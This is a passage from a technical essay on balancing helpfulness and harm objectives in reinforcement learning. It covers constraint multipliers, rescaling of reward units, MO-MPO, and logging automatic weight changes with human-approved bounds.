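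The multiplier never falls below zero. In this example, the step is 50 and the multiplier is the number of helpfulness points each harmful answer loses.

| Round | Harmful answers | Change in multiplier | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3% | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2% | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.6% | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 3.3 |

If a new scorer multiplies every helpfulness score by 1.5, a penalty of 3.3 becomes equivalent to only 2.2 points on the old scale, so harmful answers become more common and the multiplier rises. It settles at 4.95 (1.5 × 3.3), which returns the policy to where it was. This correction takes about seven rounds if the rate of harmful answers exceeds the limit by half a percentage point on average.

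A change of units is much worse when it affects the signal that the limit applies to. Suppose the average harm score may not exceed 0.10, and a new scorer halves every harm score. The measured average drops to 0.05, the multiplier falls, and the policy allows more harm until the average is 0.10 again. That equals 0.20 on the old scale, or twice the harm, but the logged average is still within the limit. The team has to rescale the limit itself by the same ratio as the harm scores, to 0.05.

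*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) expresses its limits as rates of violation, such as collisions in at most 1 percent of drives. Such a limit does not depend on arbitrary units as long as the definition of a violation stays fixed. But if a violation means a harm score above 0.5, recalibrating the scorer changes which cases count as violations and so moves the limit again.

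A driving model was trained with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. Before this training, the car stayed within the drivable area in 78.9 percent of the real scenes. Training with equal fixed weights lowered that to 66.1 percent or less, because the model learned to make faster progress instead. Training with multipliers raised it to 92.8 percent, which was still below the target of 99 percent, and reduced progress somewhat.

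That result required standardising each signal before applying the multipliers. When Girgis and colleagues summed the rewards before standardising, as GRPO normally does, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the figure reached only 88.7 percent. The spread of each signal changed the effective weight of the multipliers.

A limit also gives an agent no reward for doing better than required. In a small test world, agents with well-behaved multipliers let their violation rate rise towards the permitted 1 percent. Designers should therefore set a limit at a violation rate they would accept permanently.

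### Preferences that ignore the reward scale

Setting a limit requires knowing what level is achievable. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, point out that this is often hard, for instance when nobody knows how much effort a robot's motors will need. With their method, MO-MPO, users specify only how much influence each objective should have.

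For each objective, the program works out an improved version of the current policy that may differ from it by at most a set amount, measured as a KL divergence. It then trains one policy to imitate all these versions. An objective with a larger allowance has more influence. To build each version, the program multiplies the probability of every action by

exp(value of the action / temperature)

and adjusts the temperature until the version just uses up its allowance. If someone multiplies all the rewards for an objective by 20, the temperature also becomes 20 times as large and the ratio stays the same.

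Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a choice between three actions. One was best for the first objective, one was best for the second, and one was a compromise. They then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. A weighted sum switched to the action that was best for the first objective, even when the weights were 0.1 for that objective and 0.9 for the second. MO-MPO made the same choices as before. In a harder test with a simulated running humanoid, they made the energy penalty ten times as large. The humanoid no longer ran well with policies trained on a weighted sum, but it did with those trained with MO-MPO.

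The temperature adjusts to the size of the values whatever the cause, so MO-MPO also cancels real changes, such as actions coming to differ three times as much on one objective. It would probably also magnify the noise in a saturated term, because the temperature falls until the objective reaches its allowed influence. MO-MPO therefore suits designers who want to fix each objective's influence, but it is a poor choice where a unit of harm should always carry the same weight.

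### When automatic retuning hides the price

Automatic retuning can itself be a form of silent reweighting. Suppose users begin to make riskier requests, and a multiplier rises from 3.3 to 9.9 to keep harmful answers at 1 percent. The assistant now gives up three times as much helpfulness to avoid each harmful answer, but the safety chart stays flat. The change is not strictly silent, because the program has altered a nominal weight that anyone could look up, but people soon stop noticing a weight that changes every day.

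The risk depends on what each method holds fixed.

| Method | Held fixed | Free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the unit ratio | Exchange rate | Each term's share of the variance |
| Learned Ranking Function | Minimum correlation with each secondary outcome | Exchange rate |
| Automated Constraint Targeting | Minimum level of each guardrail metric | Exchange rate |
| PRL-PUTS, once retrained | Exchange rate between saves and related views | How often each occurs |
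| Limits with multipliers | Maximum rate of violations | Exchange rate |
| MO-MPO | Each objective's influence on the policy | Exchange rate |

Both YouTube papers report how far the metrics moved but not which weights kept them stable, so readers can't tell what was given up for that stability. Wu and colleagues limit this loss by choosing the weights that disturb the main objective least, but even the smallest disturbance that meets a target can be large.

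The trade-off between objectives can shift without anything being wrong. A company that has promised to keep harmful answers below 1 percent should expect to give up more on its other objectives when requests become riskier. The shift becomes a problem when it goes far enough that the owners of the objectives would have reconsidered, but nobody asks them.

The remedy is to log every multiplier and automatic weight next to the unit ratios, and to set bounds beyond which a person must decide. Dividing the multiplier by the unit ratio of helpfulness gives the weight in launch units. If the multiplier rises from 3.3 to 4.95 while the unit ratio rises to 1.5, the weight in launch units is still 3.3 and nobody needs to act. If the multiplier reaches 9.9 with the same unit ratio, that weight has doubled to 6.6. With a bound of, say, 1.5 times the approved weight, this increase would go to the owners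 for a decision.

When the multiplier enforces a safety limit, the program should let it rise past the upper bound and alert the owners. If the program held it at the bound, violations would exceed the limit while the owners decided what to do. The program should get the owners' approval before letting the multiplier fall below the lower bound, since a fall may mean that the harm scorer has become more lenient. A release should also be blocked if the multiplier has reached its maximum and the limit is still unmet, as in the driving experiment.

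The team should measure the bounds from the last price a person approved, not from the previous day's price, so that small rises can't add up unnoticed.
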